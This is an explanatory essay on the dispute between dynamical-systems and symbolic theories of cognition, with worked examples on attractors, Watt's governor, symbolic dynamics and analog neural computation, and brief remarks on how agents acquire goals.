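# The dynamical-systems critique of symbolic cognition, and what it implies for agents whose values are not hand-written

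## Symbol systems and dynamical systems: the background

The dynamical-systems approach to cognition is a family of theories that treat a mind, or a mind together with its body and surroundings, as a set of quantities that change continuously and influence one another. It developed in the 1980s and 1990s in opposition to the symbolic approach, which holds that thinking applies rules to discrete tokens that stand for things, much as a computer program applies instructions to data. The dispute is primarily about people and animals, but it also bears on how to build artificial agents. The symbolic approach places an agent's knowledge and aims in expressions that somebody could in principle find and read, while the dynamical approach places them in the way the whole system tends to change.

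### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the symbolic view its standard formulation in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that produces, over time, a changing collection of symbol structures, or expressions. Symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and the machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The definition also requires, among other things, that a symbol may designate any expression and that expressions stay as they are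 until some process changes them. It comes close to describing a general-purpose computer, as Newell and Simon intended.

They hypothesised that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any symbol system of adequate size can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency), and that anything that shows general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system (necessity). They had in mind intelligence of roughly human scope, where behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

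The claims of sufficiency and necessity need different evidence. For sufficiency, Newell and Simon pointed to twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work, interpreted visual scenes and played chess against serious amateurs. For necessity, they pointed to psychologists' work recording people thinking aloud about a problem and then writing programs to model what they did. They called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and allowed that it could be false. They also counted in its favour the absence of any rival specific enough to compete, which dynamical theorists later tried to supply. A creature that acted intelligently without symbols would refute only the claim of necessity. Even then, a defender could cite the words "on analysis" and reply that the symbols might be present at a level of description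 that nobody has yet examined.

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was about how intelligent systems solve problems. They held that to state a problem is to designate a test that solutions must pass and a generator of candidate solutions. Because no real machine can try every candidate, intelligence consists largely in searching well, by generating promising candidates early.

### Sense, model, plan, act

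The best-known early robot built on these lines is Shakey, a wheeled rack of electronics with a television camera, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe how it worked in *Shakey*, a retrospective whose contributors include two of the robot's builders. Shakey's world was half a dozen rooms with large painted blocks. The software represented that world as statements in formal logic, such as "the robot is at these coordinates", "this door is open" and "that box is in room 2". A planning program called STRIPS took a goal and searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the current description into one where the goal held. Lower layers of software then turned each action into commands to the motors and the camera.

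Critics call this arrangement the sense-model-plan-act framework, a name the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave it. The robot senses the world, builds a model of it, plans inside the model and then carries out the plan. While planning, the program can ignore the actual world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that Shakey's success depended on its rooms. The walls were a single colour with dark baseboards, each face of a block was painted its own colour, and the only moving thing apart from the robot was a human "gremlin" who might shift one block in a run of many hours. Even so, the robot was extremely slow, and most of its computing went into perception and model-building, with little for planning or action. Brooks's other example is an American military project of the early 1980s to make a vehicle follow a road. The first attempts built three-dimensional models of the road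 ahead, which were absurdly wrong. Two teams then got vehicles to drive without such a model, by finding the road in the camera image and steering to stay on it.

Shakey was a less pure case than this suggests. Kuipers and colleagues stress that a supervising program monitored each plan as it ran, replanned when something went wrong, and skipped ahead when the robot happened to end up closer to its goal. Actions such as going through a doorway ran as loops that repeatedly checked a short list of conditions and carried out the step paired with the first true one. The sense-model-plan-act label fits Shakey's upper layers well but its lower ones rather badly.

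### Cybernetics and connectionism

The dynamical alternative is older than the symbolic programs it opposed. Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener and others developed in the 1940s, studied control and communication in animals and machines, usually with differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change. Brooks credits the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby with stating explicitly in 1952 that one must model an organism and its environment together to understand what the organism does. W. Grey Walter used cybernetic principles to build small robots that sought goals and learned. According to Port's *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2002), Ashby even proposed that dynamical models might account for all of cognition.

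Port says little came of it because researchers lacked the mathematical methods and computing tools. Brooks blames vacuum tubes, which made small self-contained robots hard to build, and the lack of any way to break a description of behaviour into parts. Neither explanation shows that the approach was wrong. Meanwhile, the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name also established search as the field's main technique, and search was easy to program on a digital computer.

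Connectionism, a third party to the debate, models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal of its own. A learning procedure adjusts the weights, typically by comparing the network's answers with correct ones, so nobody writes them by hand. The first wave of this work, on devices called perceptrons, had a procedure guaranteed to find suitable weights for a single unit if they existed, but no good way to train several layers. It subsided after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique in 1969. The second wave began in 1986 with backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight, in any layer, contributes to the network's error.

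Connectionism does not fit clearly into either the symbolic or the dynamical approach. In a trained network, a temporary pattern of activity across many units represents a face or a letter, and the same units take part in many other patterns. Port observes that such a pattern can represent something but is a poor symbol in the traditional sense, because it is not a separate token that can be moved around. Port also counts these networks as dynamical systems, but notes that not all of them deal with continuous time. Brooks objected in 1991 that hardly any of them had a body or a world to act in. Both points matter more now because present-day language models are networks with learned weights.

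### One equation

Most of the dynamical vocabulary can be learned from a single equation:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is a quantity that changes, such as the activity of a nerve cell, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The parameter h is an outside influence, held fixed for now. A *dynamical system*, in the broad sense, is some quantities and a rule for how they change given their present values. The *state space* is the set of all states the system can be in, which for a single number x is a line.

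When h = 0, the right-hand side at x = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, which is positive, so x rises. At x = 2 it is 2 − 8 = −6, so x falls quickly. x stops changing only where x − x³ = 0, at −1, 0 and 1. Near −1 and 1 a small displacement shrinks, roughly as e^(−2t), and near 0 it grows as e^t. So −1 and 1 are *attractors*, states that nearby states move towards and stay near, and 0 is a repeller. Every positive starting value ends up at 1 and every negative one at −1. These two sets of starting values are the attractors' *basins of attraction*, and the repeller at 0 is the border between them.

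Now vary h. A positive h pushes x upwards and a negative h pushes it down.

| h | Attractors | Unstable point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none |
| −0.2 | −1.09 and 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 and 1.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none |

Between h = −0.2 and h = 0.2 the attractors shift only a little, but well outside that range one of them disappears. The threshold depends on the local peak of x − x³, which is 2/√27, about 0.385, at x = 0.58. Once h drops below −0.385, the right-hand side is negative for every positive x, so no attractor remains there. A *bifurcation* is a change of this kind in the number or stability of attractors as a parameter varies smoothly. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, use the same equation, with the same thresholds at h = ±0.385, to test a method by which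 a neural network learns a system's attractors from recorded behaviour.

If the system starts at 1 with h = 0 and h then falls slowly, the state slides down to about 0.58. As h passes −0.385, the state drops to the one remaining attractor, near −1.15. When h returns to 0, the state moves only to −1, and it stays on the lower side until h exceeds +0.385. The state therefore depends on the history of h as well as its current value. This is called *hysteresis*, and it also occurs in perception. Riley and Holden (2012), in *Dynamics of cognition*, describe experiments on speech in which a silent gap follows an "s" sound. People hear "say" when the gap is short and "stay" when it is long, and the gap at which they switch depends on whether the experimenter has been lengthening or shortening it.

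Real systems are noisy, and noise can push a state out of its basin without any bifurcation. In *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, Berglund and Gentz (2001) treat such a system as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, and give a formula for how the typical wait before an escape grows with the height of the ridge between them. For the equation above at h = 0, the wait is on the order of 3,000 time units at a noise level of 0.25 and about 270,000 at a noise level of 0.2. This kind of stability is a matter of degree, and it falls steeply as the noise increases.

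The last concept is *coupling*, in which two systems continuously influence how each other change. So far h has acted on x, but x has not acted on h. If the surroundings also respond, so that h falls slowly while x is positive and rises slowly while x is negative, then x oscillates indefinitely. It stays near 1 until h falls below −0.385, then drops and stays low until h rises above 0.385, when it jumps back up. Neither part would oscillate alone, because x settles down when h is fixed and h only drifts when x is fixed. The state space is now a plane, and the attractor is a closed loop in it, which Riley and Holden call a limit cycle. This kind of example appealed to people who think about animals in environments because the behaviour depends on both the system and its surroundings.

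The equation also shows why the two camps are hard to separate. Pushing h beyond 0.385 sends x to the upper attractor, where it stays after the push ends, so the system stores one bit. Port points out that hardware engineers use the same principle when they design memory cells, in which strong attractors pull the voltage to "zero" or "one" before the next clock tick. Port concludes that digital models are a special case of dynamical ones. But if every computer is a dynamical system in this broad sense, calling the brain one doesn't settle the dispute. The two camps have to be disagreeing about which description explains what the system does.

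### The critics and their book

Five people did much to turn these tools into a case against the symbolic view. Scott Kelso, who studies human movement, showed that people moving two fingers in rhythm switch abruptly between patterns, and modelled the switch as a bifurcation. Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that acted without a central model of the world. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce small artificial nervous systems and analysed each one together with its body and environment. Robert Port, a linguist at Indiana University, worked on timing in speech and hearing. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher, stated the general claim, called the *dynamical hypothesis*, that natural cognitive agents are dynamical systems (in a narrower sense than the one above) and should be understood as such. Their claims differ in strength. Brooks held that complete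 internal models of the world are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. Port denied that computation can explain most of cognition, yet saw no conflict between dynamics and ordered operations on discrete symbols, and conceded that nobody could say how a neurally plausible dynamical model would do long division. A result about finger movement may support Kelso's model without adding much support for van Gelder's hypothesis.

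In 1995 Port and van Gelder edited *Mind as Motion*, the volume that brought the approach together. *'Mind as Motion' annct & web page*, an announcement that Ellis (1995) forwarded to a mailing list, describes the book as the first comprehensive presentation of the dynamical approach. Its eighteen chapters range from motor control and infant development to decision making, grammar and clinical interviews, and Beer wrote the one on autonomous agents. Colin Clifford, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, noted that some chapters, such as Jeffrey Elman's on language, are as much connectionist as dynamical. In Clifford's view, the contributors shared the belief that dynamics offers the best way to understand natural cognitive systems.

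The dispute bears on how designers give agents goals. In a symbol system, a goal is an expression that states the test a solution must pass. Shakey's operators, for example, typed its goals on a teletype. The system dx/dt = x − x³ + h can also settle at a value, such as 1 when h = 0, but nothing in it designates that value. The tendency follows from the form of the equation, and in a network, training can produce such a tendency without anyone writing it down. Even if minds do not run on written rules, that does not settle whether an agent's values should be written as rules, because a fact about how minds work is not by itself a reason to design machines the same way. A designer who leaves the rules unwritten still has to choose the training that replaces them.

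## The conceptual argument: Watt's governor, time and embeddedness

Van Gelder's best-known argument against the symbolic view, in his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, compares two devices for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed as it drives machinery through a flywheel. Boiler pressure fluctuates, and the load changes as workers connect and disconnect machines, so the throttle valve, which admits steam to the pistons, needs constant adjustment. One device resembles a computer program. The other is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. Van Gelder suggested that minds may be more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

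### Two ways to regulate an engine

The computational governor is imaginary. It follows a list of instructions from van Gelder, quoted in Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The device measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, and turns the valve. Then it starts again. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler 1993), a sympathetic account of the argument, lists the parts the device would need: a speedometer, a pressure gauge, calculators for the discrepancy and for the adjustment, something to turn the valve, and an executive to keep the steps in order. The parts pass one another signals that stand for speeds and pressures. The device follows the same sense-model-plan-act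 cycle as Shakey, on a very small scale.

Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that turns with the steam engine's flywheel. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the spindle slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

If θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, the equation for the arm is

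d²θ/dt² = w² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here w is the speed of the spindle in radians per second (the engine's speed times a constant for the gearing), l is the length of the arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third damps the movement, so the arms settle instead of swinging forever.

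The arms are at rest when their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which requires sin θ (w² cos θ − g/l) = 0. Either the arms hang straight down, or cos θ = g/(l w²). Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the raised position exists only when w² is greater than g/l. For arms of 0.5 m, g/l is 19.62, so the threshold spindle speed is about 4.43 radians per second, or 42 revolutions a minute. Above that speed, the hanging position becomes unstable and the arms rise to a new attractor, so the governor too has a bifurcation.

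| Spindle speed (rad/s) | cos θ | Resting angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.785 | 38° |
| 6 | 0.545 | 57° |
| 7 | 0.400 | 66° |

These figures hold the spindle's speed fixed, as if someone had disconnected the arms from the valve. On a working engine, the arm angle sets the valve, the valve affects the speed, and the speed feeds back into the equation for the angle. Van Gelder only sketched the engine's own equation. As Wheeler sets it out, engine speed is a parameter of the governor and a variable of the engine, while the valve setting, which depends on the arm angle, is a parameter of the engine, so the two systems are coupled.

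The computational governor also has to store the desired speed as a number, because one of its steps compares the actual speed with it. Watt's governor contains no such number. The speed at which its engine settles depends on the arms, the gearing and the linkage, and also on the load. A heavy load needs more steam, so the arms have to rest lower, which requires the spindle to turn more slowly. If a heavy load requires an angle of 38° and a light one 57°, the spindle will turn at 5 radians per second under the heavy load and 6 under the light one. By choosing the parts, the engineer gave the engine a target speed that varies with the load, without writing a target down anywhere.

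### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder found five differences between the computational governor and Watt's. The computational governor uses representations. It is divided into homunculi, specialised units that each solve one part of the task. It measures, computes and acts in sequence. It runs on its own timing, while Watt's governor follows the engine's. Finally, it is best described by an algorithm, and Watt's by differential equations. Wheeler points out that these differences are not independent, because van Gelder defines homunculi and computation in terms of representations. If the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, most of the contrast disappears.

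Van Gelder denied that the governor uses representations, observing that standard explanations of it never mention them. Bechtel replies that an explanation invokes representation if it relies on one state standing in for another, whatever words it uses, and that the explanation of the governor does. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt inserted the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Somebody who did not understand the device would need to be told this.

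Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and that in any case there is no good correlation. Suppose the spindle speeds up suddenly from 5 to 6 radians per second. At that moment the arms are still at 38°, although they are accelerating outwards at about 5.35 radians per second squared, and the valve has not moved. The angle matches the speed only once the system has settled, but the governor is useful because of what it does before then. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, but prefers an account on which a state represents something if some user relies on it to stand in for that thing. The valve is such a user, so the lag means only that the arms misrepresent the speed for a while, as a thermometer misrepresents the temperature when someone has just carried it out of a warm house. Bechtel borrows a more extreme case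 from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks because detecting them is its function.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was about coupling. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously determine each other, and he thought "standing for" was too simple a notion to describe that relationship. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also influences. I find it hard to disagree, since a speedometer reading stands for a car's speed even when the driver uses it to correct that speed.

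Bechtel has the better of this exchange, but the result matters less because the standard for representation is so broad. By the same standard, Bechtel allows that a molecule in a fermenting cell carries information about the cell's need for energy. If that counts, having representations no longer distinguishes symbol systems from anything else. Bechtel separates the *function* of a representation, which is to stand in for something, from its *format*, and suspects that dynamicists object to one format, the sentence-like structures of classical programs. Watt's governor has no such structures, and it cannot combine its states, copy them, or store one for use when the engine is absent. The governor never has to deal with an absent engine, whereas planning and reasoning often concern things that are absent.

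### From the governor to the mind

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, takes the opposite view to Bechtel, granting that van Gelder is right about the governor but denying that anything follows about minds. Van Gelder had offered the governor as a counterpart to the Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object that other kinds of computer have been proved equivalent to, whereas the governor is a single physical device, and there is no theorem to settle whether a brain is "relevantly similar" to it. The governor also isn't a building block, as the artificial neuron is for connectionists. It is therefore only an analogy, and Eliasmith thinks connectionists had already drawn its lessons.

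Eliasmith also finds an inconsistency. Van Gelder had claimed that a device with any one of representation, computation, sequential operation and homunculi will normally have the rest. Yet van Gelder also allowed dynamical models to have representations, such as attractors and trajectories, knowing that a psychology without any would look like behaviourism, the movement that tried to explain behaviour without inner states and lost most of its following around 1960. Eliasmith reasonably asks why the arm angle would not count as a representation on so broad a view, and van Gelder's four arguments do not answer that question.

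The governor does support a more modest conclusion, that we cannot infer from the description of a task that whatever performs it must be running a program. The engineer's problem, described in words, seems to require measurement and calculation, but the governor solves it without doing either in separate steps. This weakens one argument for Newell and Simon's claim of necessity, but it does not show how many mental tasks resemble steadying an engine.

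### The dynamical hypothesis

Van Gelder later gave the hypothesis a stricter form, which goes some way to meet Eliasmith's complaint that nobody could tell which systems belonged to the class. It has two parts:

- The *nature hypothesis* is about what agents are. For every kind of cognitive performance by a natural agent, the agent instantiates some quantitative system, at the highest level of causal organisation relevant to that performance, and performances of that kind are behaviours of that system.
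- The *knowledge hypothesis* is about science. Researchers can and should understand that organisation by building dynamical models, using the mathematics of dynamics and adopting its general outlook.

An agent instantiates a system when the system's variables are features of the agent. One person therefore instantiates many systems at once, perhaps one for coordinating the fingers and another for making choices. The variables can be larger in scale than the firing rates of nerve cells, and some may lie outside the body.

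The most important term here is "quantitative". A system is quantitative in state if its behaviour depends systematically on the distances between its states. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h, for example, states that lie close together change at nearly the same rate. A system may also be quantitative in time, which means that the amount it changes depends on how much time has passed. The strictest grade requires a system's rates of change to depend on its current rates of change. Watt's governor meets this requirement because friction makes the acceleration of its arms depend on their velocity.

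Van Gelder contrasts such systems with digital computers, which have to meet four requirements. Their variables take discrete values that the machine can distinguish reliably. Their time is only a sequence of steps. An algorithm, a finite recipe that refers only to the discrete values, determines each transition. Their states have a systematic interpretation, under which the machine's behaviour makes sense as, say, arithmetic or chess. Distance between states or between times has no role. A Turing machine responds to which symbol is on the tape, regardless of how "far" that symbol is from another, and its time steps could be labelled with names from a telephone directory instead of numbers.

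The hypothesis covers only evolved, biological agents, and van Gelder says it need take no stand on artificial cognition in digital computers. So it could be true of every animal even if a digital program could think.

The hypothesis also allows exceptions, despite the words "every kind". If mental arithmetic turned out to be literal symbol manipulation, van Gelder would concede that case and keep the general claim. He was reluctant to concede it in advance because seeming to see numerals in the mind's eye does not put numerals in the brain, just as imagining the Eiffel Tower does not put a tower there. Allowing exceptions is reasonable, but it means no single counterexample could refute the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from many models of many abilities.

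### The argument from time

Van Gelder's general arguments start from the track record of dynamics in other sciences, which he admits has little weight by itself. He and Port relied most on the argument that cognition happens in real time. A symbolic program specifies the order of its steps but not how long each one takes, while a differential equation gives the timing automatically.

In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two versions of this argument and rejects both. The first starts from Port and van Gelder's claim that a cognitive system has a state at every instant of continuous time. This threatens symbolic models only if the states at nearby instants are different *cognitive* states. Port and van Gelder thought this obviously followed from cognitive processes being physical. Weiskopf replies that it does not, because even if every mental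 state is a physical state, many physical changes may make no mental difference. For example, chemicals drift across the gaps between nerve cells from one millisecond to the next, and a person may be having the same thought throughout.

Port and van Gelder gave tennis as an example of a task that seems to require a continuum of inner states. Weiskopf answers that a player only needs to distinguish things finely enough to hit the ball, and that discarding detail is a large part of cognition. Nerve cells themselves send signals along their fibres as all-or-nothing pulses, probably because finely graded signals would get lost on the way.

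The other version is that timing matters to how well a system performs, which Weiskopf accepts. But a symbolic theorist can add assumptions about how long each basic operation takes. Critics call these additions ad hoc. Weiskopf replies that other experiments and facts about nerve cells can constrain them, and that dynamicists make timing assumptions too. Decision field theory, a dynamical model of choice that van Gelder admired, has a parameter for the time each comparison takes, and its creators set it by fitting the data. This dispute reflects a disagreement about what psychology is for. Symbolic theorists want generalisations that hold across creatures built of different materials, and regard speed as a property of the material. Weiskopf says a model that captured every movement of one infant would be little better than "mathematical biography".

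Weiskopf's reply to the first version seems decisive. The reply to the second is weaker for tasks like governing an engine, where being late is a way of being wrong. Suppose a controller corrects an error x in the speed at a rate proportional to the error, but works from a reading that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

The error dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, about 1.57. With k = 2 per second, the reading must be less than about 0.79 seconds old. A device that takes a full second to work out each correction will make the engine swing more and more wildly, even if every calculation is right. Any account of what this system can do therefore has to include time. However, the same limit applies to swinging arms and electronic circuits, and a digital controller that takes a hundredth of a second works very well. The example supports including time in the theory of such tasks, but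 leaves open whether the controller that meets the deadline is a symbol system.

### Embeddedness and self-organisation

Van Gelder next argues that cognition is embedded in a nervous system, a body and an environment. If dynamics gives the best account of all three, a dynamical account of cognition will be easier to connect with them than a symbolic one. Port and van Gelder went further and wrote that the true cognitive system is a single system that includes all three.

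Eliasmith (1996), in *The third contender*, objects that embeddedness conflicts with the dynamicists' aim of describing cognition with only a few variables. If there is no boundary between a person and the environment, the model has to include the weather and billions of other brains, and nobody could measure its starting state or interpret its output. Dynamicists can avoid this by using collective variables, each of which summarises the behaviour of many parts, but then it is often unclear what the variables correspond to.

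The objection goes too far in one respect. A model that couples two systems need not include everything else that affects them. The model of Watt's governor has a handful of variables and leaves out the weather. Van Gelder says that the investigator chooses the variables, and the world then determines whether they form a system. But this freedom to choose also weakens the argument from embeddedness. Even the calculation of the resting angles above treated the governor separately from the engine and held the speed constant. Discrete devices, including Shakey's planner, can also work well enough in a continuous world. The difficulty of connecting unlike systems is a practical reason to favour dynamics, and its strength depends on how often the connection fails.

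Van Gelder's remaining argument concerns how cognition arises. No engineer designed or maintains the brain's very complex structure, so it must organise itself. Self-organisation seems to require many parts that constrain one another at the same time, and dynamical systems theory is the main mathematics for describing such interactions. Van Gelder concludes that an account of what cognition is will fit with an account of how it arises only if both are dynamical.

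This argument is the most relevant to agents whose values nobody writes down, because it concerns order that nobody designed. Its weakness is that one kind of process can produce a different kind of thing. Chemistry and natural selection are continuous, mutually constraining processes in van Gelder's sense, yet they produced the genetic code, in which three-letter sequences from a four-letter chemical alphabet specify amino acids according to a nearly universal table. Development and learning might likewise build something that works by rules and symbols. Van Gelder considered none of these arguments conclusive and offered them as reasons to keep testing the dynamical hypothesis.

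### Is everything a dynamical system?

The most common complaint about the hypothesis is that it is trivially true, because anything that changes is a dynamical system in the broad sense. The early form of the hypothesis was open to this complaint, because van Gelder (1992), in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, accepted the philosopher Marco Giunti's demonstration that computers are dynamical systems too. A Turing machine's total state consists of the symbols on its tape, the position of the reading head and the head's internal state. Its table of instructions is a rule that takes each total state to the next. At that stage, van Gelder thought the two camps differed in the kind of dynamical system they proposed and the concepts they used to analyse it.

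The stricter formulation gives a better answer. A desktop computer instantiates a quantitative system, made up of the voltages in its circuits. But when it calculates someone's taxes, the highest relevant level is the program, where distances between states do not matter. So the claim that people are quantitative systems at the highest relevant level could be false, and defenders of the symbolic view believe it is. The two hypotheses differ in content even if dynamics and computation are mathematically compatible. The formulation lacks a test for which level is relevant to a given ability, so in practice researchers have to build rival models and see which explains more.

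Dynamical models also explain in different ways. Bechtel distinguishes explanations that derive an event from a general law, as one derives the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume, from mechanistic ones, which identify a system's parts and what each contributes. He thought that some dynamical models explain by laws, but that Watt's governor, with its flywheel, arms and valve, suits a mechanistic explanation. Zednik (2011) argues that the usual association of dynamics with laws is misleading. The equation for Kelso's finger movements works like a law, but some research on infants' reaching and on Beer's simulated agents uses the same mathematics to describe mechanisms. A mechanistic model may contain parts that represent things, so a researcher can adopt dynamical tools without giving up representations.

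Beer's simulated agents are among the approach's main examples. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2023), Beer wrote that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything, and that dynamical work on cognition is too varied to fall under a single "dynamical hypothesis". Beer proposes a more specific framework that combines dynamics with ideas about bodies, surroundings, nervous systems and the biological origins of cognition. On this view, the mathematics is a language for describing models, and any claim about minds has to come from a particular model.

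## What mathematics says about dynamics, computation and internal models

Van Gelder thought researchers should decide which level of description explains a given ability by comparing competing models. Parts of the dispute don't depend on that comparison, because they concern what is possible. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked mainly on two such questions: whether a system that changes continuously can also compute with symbols, and whether anything that copes well with its world must contain a model of that world.

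### Symbols from a continuous quantity

A simple dynamical system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). From 0.2, the path is 0.2, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, to two decimals. If L stands for a value below 0.5 and R for any other, the path becomes L R R L R. Symbolic dynamics is the branch of mathematics that studies systems through such strings.

The string loses very little information about the path, because each further letter narrows down where the path began.

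| Letters so far | Possible starting values |
|---|---|
| L | 0 to 0.5 |
| L R | 0.146 to 0.5 |
| L R R | 0.146 to 0.309 |
| L R R L | 0.146 to 0.222 |
| L R R L R | 0.183 to 0.222 |

An infinite string identifies exactly one starting value, and applying the map once amounts to deleting the string's first letter. Apart from some borderline cases, every string of Ls and Rs belongs to some starting value, so no grammar restricts the order of the letters. Changing the 4 to 3.8 introduces a grammar. After the first few steps, x stays between about 0.18 and 0.95, and the map sends every value between 0.18 and 0.5 to somewhere between 0.56 and 0.95. An R therefore always follows an L, although nobody put letters or rules into the equation. A machine that stored only the last letter could enforce this rule.

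The position of the cut matters. Both 0.2 and 0.8 lead to 0.64, so a cut at 0.9 would give them identical letters forever, while the cut at 0.5 gives them different first letters.

In a January 2026 postscript to the notes *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that large physical systems have several true descriptions, and that the variables in the coarser ones summarise many finer ones. For example, a wave can cross the Atlantic although no water molecule does. The coarse variables can include discrete symbols that follow the kinds of rules computer scientists study. Shalizi therefore calls the idea of a categorical opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided".

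The map shows that a continuous system can have an exact symbolic description, but not that the map is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, let alone that a brain is. L represents nothing, and the map does not respond to letters. The values 0.1 and 0.4 are both L, but the original map sends 0.1 to 0.36 and 0.4 to 0.96, so the current letter does not determine the next one. Van Gelder required that a digital computer's discrete values determine what it does. He replied to critics that translating a system's path into symbols no more makes it a digital computer than simulating the solar system makes the solar system one. A computer's memory cell, with its two strong attractors, meets his requirement. Shalizi leaves open whether the nervous system has symbols like those of classical cognitive science. Much of mental life may have no useful symbolic description, or one that looks nothing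 like what psychologists imagined.

In a 1998 reply to van Gelder, one of two that Shalizi recommends, the physicist James Crutchfield argued that dynamics cannot replace an account of how a system processes information, but that the two can be combined. His method, computational mechanics, measures how much memory a continuous process has. It groups together all the past histories that give the same forecast and treats each group as one state of a machine. With the factor 4, the letters of a typical path are statistically like tosses of a fair coin, so the past doesn't help predict the next one and one state is enough. With 3.8, the machine needs at least two states, because the next letter is certain after an L and uncertain after an R.

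Crutchfield also criticised the dynamicists' tools, because dynamical systems theory had mostly studied the long-run behaviour of deterministic systems with few variables. Nervous systems are noisy, have enormous numbers of variables, and must act before they settle, which is a difficulty for explanations that rely on attractors.

In the other reply, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared the dispute to one in evolutionary biology between theories of change and theories of structure. Decision field theory, for example, takes attention and preference as given and does not explain what implements them. Symbolic theories describe the structure of concepts but not how concepts arise from anything simpler. Mitchell and Crutchfield had used simulated evolution on cellular automata and had seen useful information processing emerge without central control. These automata are rows of simple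 cells that each respond only to their neighbours. Mitchell thought it more important to understand how such processing emerges than to decide between digital and analog.

### Analog computation

One middle position is that brains compute, but with continuous quantities. Van Gelder accepted that this was compatible with the dynamical hypothesis, which rules out only digital computation. The philosopher Gerard O'Brien complained that the hypothesis therefore mixed two disputes, one about whether cognition processes representations and one about whether its machinery is digital. Connectionists typically answer yes to the first and no to the second. The complaint is fair, and it explains why people in the dynamical camp could disagree about representation.

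In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied how much analog machines could compute, using recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and sums below 0 become 0 while sums above 1 become 1. They proved that a finite network of these units can compute anything a Turing machine can, even if its weights are all rational numbers.

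Their construction stores a string of any length in the activity of one unit. Each 0 becomes the digit 1, each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits form a fraction in base 4. The string "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. To put another 1 at the front, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4, which gives about 0.953. To read the front symbol, it only needs to distinguish numbers of at least 3/4 from numbers below 1/2. Two such numbers can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head.

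If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can compute more than a Turing machine can. The infinitely many digits of a single weight could list the answers to a problem that no Turing machine can solve, and the network could read them off one at a time. But the extra power comes from the weight, and the theorem gives no method for putting the answers there.

Noise removes most of this power. In the base-4 code, the tenth symbol changes the stored number by only about two millionths, so a disturbance of that size can destroy that symbol and every symbol stored after it. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under quite general assumptions about the noise, an analog network whose output must be reliable can recognise no more than a finite automaton can. A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot check, for example, whether an arbitrarily long row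 of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones.

This result is less damaging to analog theories of mind than it sounds. A desktop computer also has finite memory, and people quickly lose track of nested brackets. Van Gelder said in 1998 that no dynamicist he knew of had tried to use powers beyond a Turing machine's. He thought the case for analog models was that their particular strengths and mistakes resemble people's, as Elman claimed for networks that process language, and only experiments can test that resemblance.

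### Computable does not mean computing

Van Gelder argued that being computable is different from computing. He was answering a common objection to the dynamical hypothesis, that any dynamical model must be computational because digital computers can run it. A digital computer can calculate the positions of the planets to any desired accuracy, but the planets are not executing the program. Likewise, a successful computer simulation of a brain would not by itself show that the brain is a digital computer.

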